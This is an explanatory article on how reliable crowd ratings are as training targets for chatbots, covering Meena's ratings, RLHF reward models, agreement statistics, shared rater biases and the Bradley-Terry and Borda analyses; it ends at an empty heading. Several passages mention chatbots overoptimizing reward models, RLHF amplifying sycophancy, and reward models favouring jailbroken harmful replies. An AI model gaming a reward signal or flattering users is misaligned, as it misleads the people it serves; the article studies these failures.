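# How reliable are crowd ratings as training targets for conversational qualities?

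## How ratings of conversation become a training objective

A chatbot starts out as a language model, a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict which word comes next. This makes it fluent, but not particularly good at answering questions or following instructions. Developers therefore put the model through a second stage, called post-training, and for much of it they have relied on raters, people who judge whether a reply makes sense, how good it is, or which of two replies is more helpful. Training then pushes the chatbot toward replies that would earn good ratings.

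Helpfulness can't be measured directly. A person's rating of it depends on the reply, but also on who the rater is, the day they rate it, and what they take "helpful" to mean. The more ratings depend on these other factors, the more a chatbot trained on them learns about its raters instead of about good conversation.

### Two questions about a reply

An early and unusually simple set of ratings comes from Meena, a chatbot Google presented in 2020. In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) asked raters whether each reply made sense given the conversation so far. Raters were to use common sense and answer no if a reply seemed confusing, illogical, out of context, factually wrong or otherwise off. If the reply made sense, they then judged whether it was specific to that conversation. For example, "That's nice" makes sense as a reply to "I love tennis,"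 but it would fit dozens of other conversations, so a rater should mark it as not specific. "Me too, I can't get enough of Roger Federer!" both makes sense and is specific. The team named the two qualities *sensibleness* and *specificity*, and counted any reply that did not make sense as not specific.

Raters are asked the follow-up question about specificity because sensibleness alone can reward bland replies. To show this, the team built GenericBot, which answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Raters labeled 70% of its replies sensible, compared with 62% for DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot that could hold a rudimentary conversation. On specificity, GenericBot scored zero and DialoGPT 39%. Averaging the two percentages put DialoGPT ahead, 51% to 35%, as anyone who had talked to both would expect.

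The raters' labels behind that 70% were reasonable. They marked "I don't know" as a sensible answer to "What is your favorite island in the world?", which it is, and they rejected "ok" as a reply to "You must have read a lot of books". But whether a reply makes sense is a poor proxy for whether it is good conversation, and a chatbot trained on that measure alone could have drifted toward GenericBot's style.

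Meena's developers trained it only to predict the next word in social media conversations, and used the ratings to compare finished chatbots. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) later fine-tuned another Google model, LaMDA, on labels of this sort.

### From the rater's screen to the model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The model writes several replies to a request, such as one for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for a career. One of about forty contractors then reads the request and ranks between four and nine replies. Software breaks the ranking into pairs, which gives six pairs for four replies and thirty-six for nine. Each pair records only which reply the contractor ranked higher.

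The developers use those pairs to train a second language model, altered to output a single number instead of text. It reads the request and a reply, and training adjusts it until the reply that the rater ranked higher tends to get the higher number. The InstructGPT team used about 33,000 requests for this. The result is a *reward model*, which predicts human ratings and can score replies that nobody has rated. It has learned to predict a rater's choice and has no separate measure of whether the career advice was good.

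In the last step, the chatbot answers new requests, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring replies more likely. This step is reinforcement learning, and the whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. A penalty keeps the chatbot close to its starting point, because optimizing for the score without limit leads to replies that the reward model overrates. The roughly 31,000 requests in this step had no human labels. Through the reward model, one contractor's opinion about career advice influences replies to requests that the contractor never saw.

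Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, followed much the same procedure at Anthropic. They noted that a gain in reward predicts that users will prefer the new chatbot if the raters represent those users and the scores stay within the range the team had checked. When they pushed toward much higher scores, this relation no longer held.

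All of these systems date from 2020 to 2022 and are now obsolete. Assistants in 2026 also learn from automatic checks of mathematics and code, and from an AI judge's scores against a written rubric, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) explains. Human choices are still in use, though. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists "preference selection" among the jobs of its crowd workers.

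### Scores and choices

Meena's raters gave *pointwise ratings*, judging each reply by itself with a yes or no. The rankings behind InstructGPT amount to *pairwise preferences*, choices of the better of two replies to the same prompt. Many projects collect both. InstructGPT's raters also scored overall quality from 1 to 7, but the reward model learned from the comparisons. Lambert says in *Lecture 8* of a course on post-training that almost everyone trains on pairwise choices and keeps the scores as supplementary data.

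A good reason to ask raters for comparisons instead of pointwise scores is that a pointwise score depends on the rater's standard. Two people who think equally well of a reply can give it different scores because they disagree about what deserves a five out of five. Some raters consistently score everything low, a habit that measurement researchers call *severity*. Severity cancels out in a comparison because a harsh rater is harsh on both replies.

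A comparison doesn't show how good either reply is, so one of two bad replies still wins. The strength of a preference can also be lost. Anthropic's interface let raters mark how strongly they preferred a reply, but Bai and colleagues dropped the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally. A choice alone also doesn't record the rater's reasons. Lambert gives the example of a question about the capital of France with two replies, "Paris." and a sentence that adds a date and the Eiffel Tower. If the rater picks the longer reply, the label is the same whether it won for being more informative or merely for being longer. The reward model can learn the difference, if at all, only from other pairs.

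Comparisons also tend to ask about broader qualities, such as helpfulness. To judge whether a reply makes sense, a rater needs little beyond the conversation and some common sense. The standard is also low. In the Meena study, raters judged that 97% of what people said in free conversation made sense. Judging whether a reply is helpful requires knowing what the person asking wanted. InstructGPT's raters had not written most of the requests, so they had to guess, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the guess could differ from what the user meant. They also asked raters to put helpfulness to the user first when labeling the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. Both are defensible definitions of "better", but they can lead raters to prefer different replies.

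Anthropic's raters wrote their own requests, so they didn't have to guess what the requester wanted. But the team chose not to define helpfulness and mostly let raters interpret it themselves. They reasoned that human feedback is most useful where people have intuitions that are easy to elicit but hard to write down. That seems right, but it also means that each rater may have applied a different definition of "helpful" to the data given that label.

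One of Bai and colleagues' test cases shows how much the wording of the rating question matters. Someone asks how the US presidential election works. One reply apologizes, admits to not knowing, and suggests a Google search. The other is fluent and confident but contains subtle errors. The test set, which Anthropic researchers wrote, counts the first reply as better, but the reward models, whose training had rewarded helpfulness, strongly favored the second. GenericBot, by contrast, had easily earned credit for making sense by saying "I don't know." The case is a little artificial, since people wrote both replies and the reward models had trained only on text from language models. The apology is certainly more honest, but it is unclear how many ordinary raters would call it more helpful.

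### Consistent marks for the wrong thing

The reliability and validity of ratings are easy to confuse. *Reliability* is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the things rated. *Validity* is whether the ratings measure the quality they are named after.

When teachers mark essays for quality of argument, the marks are unreliable if they depend mostly on how tired each teacher was, because another teacher, or the same one a week later, would give different marks. If neat handwriting sways all the teachers instead, the marks are highly reliable even though they measure handwriting rather than argument. The teachers agree with one another and repeat their marks a week later, and the essays really do differ in neatness.

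Choosing questions that raters agree on is a sound way to get consistent labels, but it can leave out qualities such as humor and empathy. After several rounds of pilots, the Meena team settled on two questions, one about sensibleness and one about specificity, partly because more subjective questions produced less agreement between raters. Agreement was already lower on specificity than on sensibleness. The team listed humor and empathy among the qualities its measure did not cover.

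To check the validity of their ratings, Adiwardana and colleagues had crowd workers judge whether replies were "human-like", and compared the results with the average of sensibleness and specificity across a set of chatbots and humans. The two measures were almost perfectly correlated, with an R² of 0.96, where 1 would mean that one measure fully predicts the other. This is somewhat reassuring, but crowd workers supplied both sets of ratings. If they share unusual preferences, those could affect both measures without weakening the correlation.

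### Errors that average out and errors that do not

Ratings can reflect disagreement among raters, changes in their judgment over time, and the make-up of the rater pool, as well as the reply itself. Disagreement is the most visible of these, as when two people label the same reply differently. The same person may also judge a reply differently a month later, through inattention or because their standard has changed. When Bai and colleagues repeated an earlier comparison of models, the gaps between the models were smaller. They attributed this mainly to a change in how the models generated text, but they also suspected that the raters had grown used to better replies or were no longer the same people.

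The make-up of the rater pool matters even if every rater is consistent. InstructGPT's contractors had passed a screening test that the developers designed, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the result reflects the preferences of a specific group, mostly those contractors and the researchers. When Anthropic's team first reviewed its raters, about twenty people had produced roughly 80% of the data.

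How much rating errors harm the trained model depends on whether they consistently favor the same kinds of reply. *Random label error*, such as a misclick or a lapse of attention, is unrelated to the features of the reply. Suppose each rater independently picks the better of two replies 70% of the time. A majority of five raters will then be right about 84% of the time, and a majority of twenty-five about 98%. Even with a single label on each pair, a reward model trained on many thousands of pairs gets a similar benefit, because the errors follow no pattern it could learn. Random error makes training data less efficient, but more data makes up for it.

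*Shared bias* is error that many labels have in common. Suppose the worse of two replies is longer, and each rater has a 60% chance of choosing it because raters prefer longer replies. A majority of five picks the wrong reply about 68% of the time, and a majority of twenty-five about 85%, so adding raters makes the wrong answer look more certain. Because length is a feature of the text, a reward model can learn this preference and apply it to every reply it scores.

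The amount of disagreement among raters is a poor measure of how much it harms the training objective. Some disagreement is noise that averages out, but some reflects real differences in what people want, and averaging then favors the majority's preferences. Agreement among comparisons can also mislead, because many of them may come from one person. A ranking of nine replies yields thirty-six comparisons, all shaped by a single rater's preferences.

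Anthropic's data show a bias that agreement among raters can conceal. The instructions told raters that lying isn't helpful and asked them to reward only replies that were both honest and helpful. Bai and colleagues expected little fact-checking, and they found that raters often preferred replies containing web links that did not work. A link looks like evidence and few people click on it, so more raters who don't click would agree with the first.

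## How reliability is calculated

Adiwardana and colleagues gave each version of their chatbot, Meena, the same 1,477 short conversations, had it write the next line of each, and had five crowd workers label every reply. The raters agreed 76% of the time about whether a reply made sense and 66% of the time about whether it was specific. *Krippendorff's alpha* was 0.42 for sensibleness and 0.30 for specificity. Alpha is 1 when raters agree perfectly, so 0.42 looks much worse than 76%, even though both are calculated from the same labels.

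### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement includes matches that happen by chance. If two raters each mark 70% of replies as sensible at random, without reading them, they will on average both say yes to 49% of the replies (0.7 × 0.7) and both say no to 9% (0.3 × 0.3), so they will agree on 58%.

Alpha removes the credit. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff’s Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as

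alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

Observed disagreement is how often two raters give the same reply different labels. Expected disagreement is how often two labels would differ if they were drawn at random from the pooled labels for all replies. Alpha is 0 when the two rates are equal.

In Krippendorff's simplest example, Meg and Owen label ten items 0 or 1 and agree on six. Fourteen of their 20 labels are zeros, so two labels drawn at random from the 20 would differ 44.2% of the time. Meg and Owen differ on 40% of the items, which is hardly better than chance, so their alpha is 0.095.

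The chance agreement for Meena can be worked out by solving the formula for expected disagreement. Raters disagreed about sensibleness 24% of the time and alpha was 0.42, so the expected disagreement was 0.24 ÷ (1 − 0.42), or about 41%. Random labels in the same proportions would therefore have agreed about 59% of the time. The same calculation gives 51% for specificity. The raters' agreement was 17 points above chance out of a possible 41 for sensibleness, and 15 out of a possible 49 for specificity. These figures are approximate because the published ones are averages over several versions of Meena, and because the calculation assumes that "agreement" means the share of rater pairs that match.

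The reliability of specificity ratings may also be underestimated. A response labeled "not sensible" can't be labeled "specific", so a disagreement about sensibleness can also produce a disagreement about specificity.

Older work on labeling often uses Cohen's kappa, which has the same structure as alpha but estimates chance agreement from how often each rater uses each label, instead of pooling everyone's labels. If one rater says yes to 80% of replies and another to 60%, chance agreement is 56% under kappa and 58% under alpha. The gap is small here, but it means that when one rater is stricter than another, alpha counts the difference fully as disagreement, while kappa partly discounts it. Alpha also works with any number of raters and with missing labels, which suits crowd work, where each reply may go to a different handful of people.

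### When nearly all the labels are the same

Because alpha corrects for chance agreement, it falls when one label dominates, even if the raters are as careful as before.

Alpha depends on what share of replies make sense as well as on how accurate the raters are. If each rater gets a sensibleness label wrong 14% of the time, whichever answer is right, any two raters will agree on about 76% of replies, as Meena's raters did. Alpha is then 0.52 if half of the replies really make sense and 0.42, the same as Meena's, if 79% do. If the chatbot improves until 95% of its replies make sense, the raters still agree 76% of the time, but alpha drops to 0.17.

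The alpha of 0.17 is correct. With a chatbot that good, about three-quarters of the "doesn't make sense" labels are rater errors, because there are so few bad replies to catch. Single labels are therefore a poor way to find the bad replies, and the low alpha reflects that. It doesn't show that the raters are careless, and it can't be compared directly with an alpha from a weaker chatbot. Today's assistants almost always make sense, so Meena's question would probably produce a low alpha now, whoever the raters were.

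### From one rater to five

Measurement researchers usually start from a model that goes back to the early twentieth century:

rating = true score + error

*Reliability in Educational Measurement* (Lee and Harris, 2025) defines a "true score" as the average result over endless repetitions of the measurement, rather than the right answer. The researcher has to decide what counts as a repetition. If a repetition means asking new raters from the same pool, and everyone in that pool likes web links, a reply with a dead link has a high true score.

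The model assumes that errors have nothing to do with true scores. The variance of the ratings, a measure of how spread out they are, is then the variance of the true scores plus the variance of the errors. Reliability is the part that belongs to the true scores:

reliability = true variance ÷ (true variance + error variance)

When several people rate each item, the usual name for this ratio is the *intraclass correlation*, or ICC.

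For yes/no labels, alpha is very nearly the ICC of a single rater. If yes is coded as 1 and no as 0, the chance that two independent labels differ is twice their variance. For Meena's sensibleness labels, the observed disagreement of 0.24 therefore corresponds to an error variance of 0.12, and the expected disagreement of 0.414 corresponds to a total variance of 0.207. The remaining variance of 0.087 reflects real differences between replies, and dividing it by the total gives an ICC of 0.42. By this measure, 58% of the variation in single sensibleness labels comes from something other than the reply, compared with 70% for specificity.

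Averaging several raters helps because their errors partly cancel. With *k* independent raters, the true variance stays the same and the error variance shrinks to one *k*th of its size. Putting this into the ratio, with *r* for the reliability of one rater, gives the *Spearman-Brown formula*:

reliability of the average = *kr* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

With five raters, the reliability of sensibleness ratings therefore rises from 0.42 to (5 × 0.42) ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.42), which is 0.78. The reliability of specificity ratings rises from 0.30 to 0.68.

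| Raters per reply | Sensibleness | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| 20 | 0.94 | 0.90 |

Reaching a reliability of 0.80, a common target, takes six raters for sensibleness and ten for specificity. The figure for specificity is approximate because its alpha had a standard deviation of 0.05 across evaluations. An alpha of 0.25 would require twelve raters, and an alpha of 0.35 would require eight.

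The Spearman-Brown formula has predicted reliability well where researchers have checked it. For *k-Rater Reliability*, Wong and Paritosh (2022) collected two new sets of ratings for 353 word pairs. In each set, thirteen people rated the similarity of each pair from 1 to 10. Single ratings from the two sets had an alpha of 0.57, and averages of thirteen had an alpha of 0.94. Using only two ratings per pair, the formula closely predicted how alpha rose as the number of ratings averaged went from one to thirteen. The same formula applies to ratings of conversation, though word similarity is simpler to judge.

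It applies only to averages, such as the share of five raters who found a reply sensible. Wong and Paritosh know of no equivalent coefficient for majority votes on yes/no labels. This is a problem because majority voting is common. The Meena team, for example, used it to label conversations with the rival chatbots Mitsuku and XiaoIce.

Wong and Paritosh recommend reporting both the reliability of a single rater and the reliability of the average rating. The single-rater figure describes the labeling process, and the figure for the average describes the data that people actually use. If a training set has only one label per reply, the reliability of each label is 0.42, however many replies the set contains.

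### Error that more raters cannot remove

The classical model has a single error term, and the Spearman-Brown formula assumes that adding raters shrinks all of it. But adding raters doesn't reduce some errors. *Generalizability theory*, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book, separates the different sources of error. A researcher collects ratings under varied conditions and estimates how much of the variance comes from each condition and from their combinations.

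A simple model divides the variance in ratings of chatbot replies into four sources. Item variance comes from real differences between replies. Rater variance includes differences in severity, and occasion variance comes from changes between rounds of rating. The residual is everything else, including lapses of attention. The sources can also interact. If Ann likes jokes more than other raters do, her taste affects her ratings of some replies and not others, which is an interaction between rater and item.

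Brennan (1992), in *Generalizability Theory*, gives an example in which students write essays on several prompts. Some students do better on one prompt than on another, and this variation (0.15) is almost four times the variation from raters ranking the students differently (0.04). With three prompts and two raters, a student's average mark has a reliability of 0.74.

If the school hired twenty raters instead of two, the Spearman-Brown formula would predict a reliability of 0.97. With Brennan's separate variances, it is only 0.82, because adding raters doesn't reduce the error from the choice of prompts. Even an unlimited number of raters would raise it only to 0.83, so the school would do better to set more essays.

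When all the raters judge a reply in the same week, the rest of the batch can skew their ratings in the same direction. If the batch contains a lot of nonsense, for example, a mediocre reply may look good to everyone by comparison. One person's tiredness averages out over several raters, but this effect doesn't, because they all share it. It also doesn't show up as disagreement, so in labels from a single round it looks like part of the real difference between replies.

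In Meena's sensibleness labels, 42% of the variance is credited to the replies. If 8 of those 42 percentage points were really due to the week of rating (the 8 is invented for illustration), five raters would still appear to have a reliability of 0.78. Their reliability for predicting what new raters would think in another week would be 0.63, and no number of raters in the original week could raise it above 0.81. Lee and Harris warn that data from one occasion tend to overstate reliability for this reason. To measure the effect, researchers need ratings of the same replies on a later occasion, as in test-retest studies.

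Reliability also depends on whether the raters are treated as a fixed set or as a sample from a larger pool. Brennan's example shows the effect with prompts. A second researcher uses the same three prompts every time and doesn't care how students would do on others, so the reliability rises from 0.74 to 0.88 on the same data. Variation that depends on the prompts used to count as error, but now it counts as part of what the researcher wants to measure. Lee and Harris show that the same thing happens when the raters are fixed.

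Whether raters' shared tastes count as error depends on what the ratings are for. If the aim is to predict what InstructGPT's contractors will prefer, their shared tastes are part of what the ratings should capture. But when predicting what users will prefer, any taste that sets the contractors apart from users is error, and a coefficient calculated only from the contractors' ratings can't detect it. A shared preference for long replies may even raise the coefficient, because it makes long replies score consistently higher than short ones. Lee and Harris treat systematic rater bias as a threat to validity, and say that such influences rarely play any part in estimates of reliability.

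Rater severity is easier to deal with. If the same raters judge every reply, a strict rater lowers all the scores equally and doesn't change the ranking. If different replies go to different raters, as often happens in crowd work, a reply can score badly because its raters were strict. Having more raters per reply reduces this error, and many-facet Rasch models estimate each rater's severity and adjust for it.

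### Where 0.67 and 0.80 come from

Researchers often treat a coefficient of 0.80 as good and anything from 0.67 to 0.80 as tolerable. Single labels for both of Meena's qualities fall well below 0.67. The five-rater averages, at 0.78 and 0.68, are in the tolerable range, though Wong and Paritosh leave open whether cut-offs for single ratings should apply to averages.

Reidsma and Carletta, in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, trace the 0.80 threshold to a 1980 book by Krippendorff on content analysis, the systematic coding of texts and other media. Researchers in that field often looked for correlations between two things they had coded by hand, and Krippendorff remarked that these tended to be statistically insignificant when reliability was below 0.80. Computational linguists later adopted the threshold for a different purpose, to decide whether labels were good enough to train a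 program on.

Reidsma and Carletta tested whether agreement between raters shows if labels are good enough to train on. They generated artificial data with known correct labels, added errors to imitate human raters, and trained a small neural network on the noisy labels. When the errors were random, the network could learn the correct labels even at very low agreement. It was more accurate than its test scores suggested, because some of the test labels were wrong.

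When the simulated raters instead overused one of the five labels, the network learned to overuse it too, and its test score was too high because the test labels had the same fault. Where the input was only weakly related to the correct label, this could happen even with kappa above 0.80. The simulation had only one input feature, but it shows that passing the cut-off does not rule out this problem. Krippendorff had advised researchers to look for patterns in the disagreement, and Reidsma and Carletta observe that computational linguists rarely did.

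A low coefficient is just as hard to interpret, because it doesn't show why raters disagree. Suppose five people split three to two on whether a reply is specific. Two of them may have skimmed it, or the instructions may not make clear whether "I love tennis too" is specific enough. The raters may also have read carefully and understood the question, but want different things from a conversation. Each of these causes would produce the same label counts but call for a different response. Careless raters need training or replacing, and unclear instructions need rewriting. If the raters have different tastes, there may be nothing to fix, and forcing them to agree would throw away information about what people want.

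Low agreement can come from the rating task rather than the raters. *Identifying Sources of Disagreement* (Bayerl and Paul, 2007) reanalyzed a study in which four teams wrote down speech sounds in phonetic symbols. Agreement was 89% when the teams used broad symbols and 64% when they used finely detailed ones. The level of detail accounted for 34% of the variance in agreement and the type of consonant for 26%. Differences between the teams accounted for only 0.4%, so hiring a fifth team would have changed very little. A simpler notation would have raised agreement but recorded less detail, much as Meena's developers got better agreement by leaving out more subjective questions.

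### Precise averages from imprecise labels

Adiwardana and colleagues considered the agreement among their raters reasonable, partly because the questions were subjective and partly because they always aggregated the labels in their final results. They were measuring the share of a chatbot's replies that made sense, so they didn't need the label on any particular reply to be correct.

The average of five sensibleness labels for one reply has a standard error of about 15 percentage points, so that average is a poor guide to whether the reply makes sense. For the average over all 1,477 replies, rater disagreement contributes an error of only about 0.4 points. The error rises to 0.9 points if we also include chance variation in which conversations are in the test.

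This assumes that the errors on different replies are independent. If twenty people did all the labeling, and their rates of saying yes varied with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, these differences alone would add about 2 percentage points of error. Reducing that error would require more raters, not more replies. Using the same raters to compare two chatbots would cancel much of it.

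The argument is sound for comparing chatbots, but it doesn't automatically apply to training. A reward model has to learn which replies are better than others, and a chatbot's average rating, however precise, contains no information about that.

Greater precision also doesn't make ratings more valid. GenericBot beat DialoGPT by eight points on sensibleness, several times the likely error, so another five raters per reply would almost certainly have put GenericBot ahead again.

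## What a reward model learns when raters disagree

When raters split over two replies, a reward model still has to give each reply a score. It uses a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952, which Lambert calls the backbone of reward modeling. The formula works well for some kinds of disagreement and badly for others.

### From choices to scores

In the *Bradley-Terry model*, every reply has a reward *r*, and the probability that a rater prefers reply A to reply B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

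P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The right-hand side is the *logistic function*, which turns any difference in rewards, or *margin*, into a probability. A margin of 0 gives 50%, 1 gives 73%, and 3 gives 95%. Conversely, if 80% of raters choose A, the margin is ln(0.8 ÷ 0.2), which is 1.39.

Training fits the rewards by minimizing a loss, which for each labeled pair is −ln P, where P is the probability the model gave to the rater's actual choice. The loss is 0.22 if the model gave that choice a probability of 80%, and 1.61 if it gave 20%. If 80 out of 100 raters choose A, the total loss is lowest when the model predicts exactly 80% for A. Predicting 99% would slightly reduce the loss on the 80 labels for A, but raise it to 4.61 on each of the 20 labels for B.

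When raters disagree about two replies, a reward model learns to score them as close in quality. A 55–45 split produces a small margin between the scores, even if raters on both sides feel strongly.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) sets out assumptions that would justify this. Each reply has a fixed true utility, which all raters are trying to measure. Each rater sees that utility with some personal error, and the difference between a rater's errors on two replies follows a logistic distribution and is independent across comparisons.

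Sun and colleagues also point out that each reply in a typical training set appears in just one comparison. By contrast, Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots, had 1.7 million comparisons of 130 chatbots, so each chatbot took part in more than 26,000 on average. With only one comparison per reply, the reward model has to estimate a reply's score from features it shares with other replies. So "80% of raters" in the examples below means the share that would emerge over many similar pairs.

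### Random flips

Suppose 80% of raters truly prefer A, but misclicks and inattention flip 20% of the labels at random. The share of labels for A is then

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

The margin shrinks from 1.39 to 0.75, but A still scores higher. Given enough labels, this holds at any flip rate below 50%. However, identifying the majority preference with the same confidence takes nearly four times as many labels.

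If the reward model only has to pick the best of several replies, only the order of the rewards matters, as Sun and colleagues argue. In reinforcement learning, the size of the margin between rewards matters too. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyzes an idealized version in which training multiplies the original probability of each reply by an exponential function of its reward. If the original chatbot was equally likely to write A or B, a margin of 1.39 in favor of A can lead it to write A four times as often as B. With the same settings, a margin of 0.75 leads it to write A only about twice as often.

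Large margins shrink proportionally more than small ones, so developers can't correct for this just by optimizing harder. If 99% of raters truly prefer a reply, flipping 20% of ratings at random reduces its share to 79% and its margin from 4.60 to 1.35.

Even the order of the rewards is only guaranteed to be right if every pair has the same flip rate. Suppose 80% of raters truly prefer a technical answer to a standard reply, and 75% prefer a simple answer to the same reply. If the technical answer is hard to judge and raters flip 20% of its labels, it wins 68% of the time. If they flip only 5% of the simple answer's labels, the simple answer wins 72.5% of the time and gets the higher reward.

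### A bias that raters share

Now suppose that 60% of raters would prefer the shorter of two replies if they read both properly, but a fifth of all labels go to the longer reply regardless, perhaps because some raters skim and long replies look thorough. The shorter reply gets 60% of the remaining four-fifths, which is 48% of all labels. Its margin falls from 0.41 to −0.08, so the reward model ranks the longer reply higher.

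If 20% of the labels had instead been flipped at random, the short reply would have stayed ahead with 56%. The bias applies to the same share of labels but changes only 12% of the total, because the other 8% would have gone to the long reply anyway. It does more damage than random flipping, despite producing fewer wrong labels, because all of its errors favor the long reply.

More labels don't help, because they only make the long reply's majority more certain.

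| Raters who truly prefer the short reply | Labels for it after 20% random flips | Labels for it when a fifth always go to the longer reply |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 56% | 48% |
| 70% | 62% | 56% |
| 80% | 68% | 64% |
| 90% | 74% | 72% |

This bias changes which reply wins only when the vote is fairly close, with fewer than 62.5% of raters preferring the short reply. But it affects the margin in every comparison. When two replies are equally good, the longer one gets 60% of the labels, a margin of 0.41. If this happens across thousands of pairs on different topics, a reward model can learn to add about 0.4 to the longer reply's score.

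The calculation assumes that the same fifth of labels goes to the longer reply however bad it is. But raters would probably notice if the longer reply were nonsense, so the bias should be weaker when the difference in quality is obvious.

Length is one of the easier biases to detect and correct, according to Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). The book also lists *prefix bias*, where the opening of a reply influences the choice too much, and sycophancy, where raters reward a chatbot for flattering users or agreeing with them. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) adds raters' state while they work. Raters who work under the same conditions may all be biased in the same direction, and checking whether they agree would not reveal the bias.

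### Two groups who want different things

Pooling raters' labels can lead a reward model to favor the response with lower average utility, even when every rater reports their own preference accurately. Suppose 60% of raters prefer response A by 5 units of utility, and 40% prefer response B by 20 units. If each rater follows the Bradley-Terry model, people in the first group choose A 99.3% of the time, and people in the second group almost never do. The pooled labels favor A by about 60% to 40%, so the reward model scores A 0.39 higher than B. But B's average utility is 5 units higher than A's, because 0.4 × 20 − 0.6 × 5 = 5.

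Raters' choices reveal very little about how strong a clear preference is, but they reveal more when raters waver. Someone who prefers a reply by 5 units chooses it 99.3% of the time, so a preference of 20 units can hardly raise that rate. If both groups' preferences were a tenth as strong, the first group would choose A 62% of the time and the second would choose B 88% of the time. The pooled labels would then favor B by 58% to 42%, as average utility does.

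*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical company that trains a college admissions chatbot on its customers' choices. Most customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid program for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This is slightly better for most customers but much worse for the students who need the grant to afford college.

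The students' income affects their choices, but the reward model has no access to it. Siththaranjan and colleagues call such information *hidden context*. A rater's identity, the day of the week, and the instructions the rater was following can also be hidden context.

It isn't obvious that a chatbot should maximize average utility. Doing so requires comparing how strong different people's preferences are, and a few people with extreme views could outweigh everyone else, which Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge could be dangerous. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) favor the average but call the choice a social and policy question. If the aim is to follow the majority, ranking A first was correct. But with three or more replies, pooled training may not follow the majority either.

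### The Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model trained on pooled ratings ranks replies by their *Borda count*, a score from a voting rule. Here, a reply's Borda count is the share of raters who prefer it to another reply, averaged over all the other replies.

The proof starts from the end of training, when changing any reward no longer lowers the loss. This requires each reply's predicted wins, added up over all its rivals, to match its actual wins. A higher reward always means more predicted wins, so the reply with more actual wins must have the higher reward.

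*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) illustrates the result with five people choosing a favorite color. Two of them rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. If a color gets one win each time a person prefers it to another color, red has 7 wins, blue 6 and green 2. Red comes first, although three of the five people prefer blue to everything else.

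Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to these votes gives rewards of about 1.55 for red, 1.24 for blue and 0 for green. These rewards imply that 58% of the group prefer red to blue, but only 40% do. No set of rewards can match all three comparisons, and the model is fitted to match each color's total number of wins, which makes its prediction for red against blue wrong.

Blue would have won if nobody had compared anything with green, so the ranking of two replies can depend on which other replies were in the data. Shirali and colleagues looked for this effect in 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, using the answers to estimate how much each group of respondents liked each option. Varying how often each option appeared in comparisons could change the Borda ranking in 306 questions and the top choice in 136.

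The proof assumes unlimited labels, equally frequent comparisons of all pairs, and a reward model that can give any score to any reply. Real reward models are more constrained, and *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) notes that a linear one can't reproduce the Borda count. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) also cites a proof that training follows pairwise majorities if only one person labels each comparison. The Borda count is therefore best read as a tendency of pooled training that individual reward models may not match exactly.

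Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda count gives the same order as average utility when individual raters' deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every reply. Under this condition, deviations in favor of A are as common as equally large deviations in favor of B. The two groups above don't meet it, since 60% of raters deviate from the average by 10 units toward A and 40% by 15 units toward B.

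Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how bad the outcome can get. Suppose a reply's utility to each rater runs from 0 to 1, and raters choose a reply worth 1 over one worth 0 in 99.3% of comparisons. If each person contributes one comparison, no method can guarantee more than about 40% of the best possible average utility, even with unlimited labels. The paper proves a guarantee of about 16% for pooled reward learning, but the guarantee can be far lower when a penalty keeps the chatbot close to its starting point. These are worst cases, so typical losses should be smaller.

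### Reward models that output a range

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose *distributional preference learning*, in which a reward model gives each reply a range of possible scores. In one version, it outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the probability that A beats B is

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) ÷ √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the logistic function. A reply that some raters love and others hate can get a large σ. A second version assigns probabilities to a fixed list of scores.

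They tested both versions on Anthropic's data, in which some labels were based on helpfulness and others on harmlessness. The reward model's input didn't show which was which. When they trained the mean-and-deviation version on helpfulness labels alone, the text of the replies accounted for 89% of the variation in utility. The figure was 77% for harmlessness labels alone and 53% for the two combined. The drop correctly indicated that something missing from the text was affecting the labels.

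They also tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts that trick chatbots into giving harmful replies. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data ranked the harmful reply above a safe one in 25% of cases. The fixed-list version reduced this to 13% when it scored each reply by the bottom 1% of its range. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model. The improvement came from this pessimistic scoring, because without it both distributional versions ranked the harmful reply higher more often than the ordinary model did.

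A large σ could come from differences in raters' values, differences in their instructions or careless rating, since Siththaranjan and colleagues count noisy decisions as hidden context too. They suggest that developers read the replies with the widest ranges to find the cause.

### Picking the highest score

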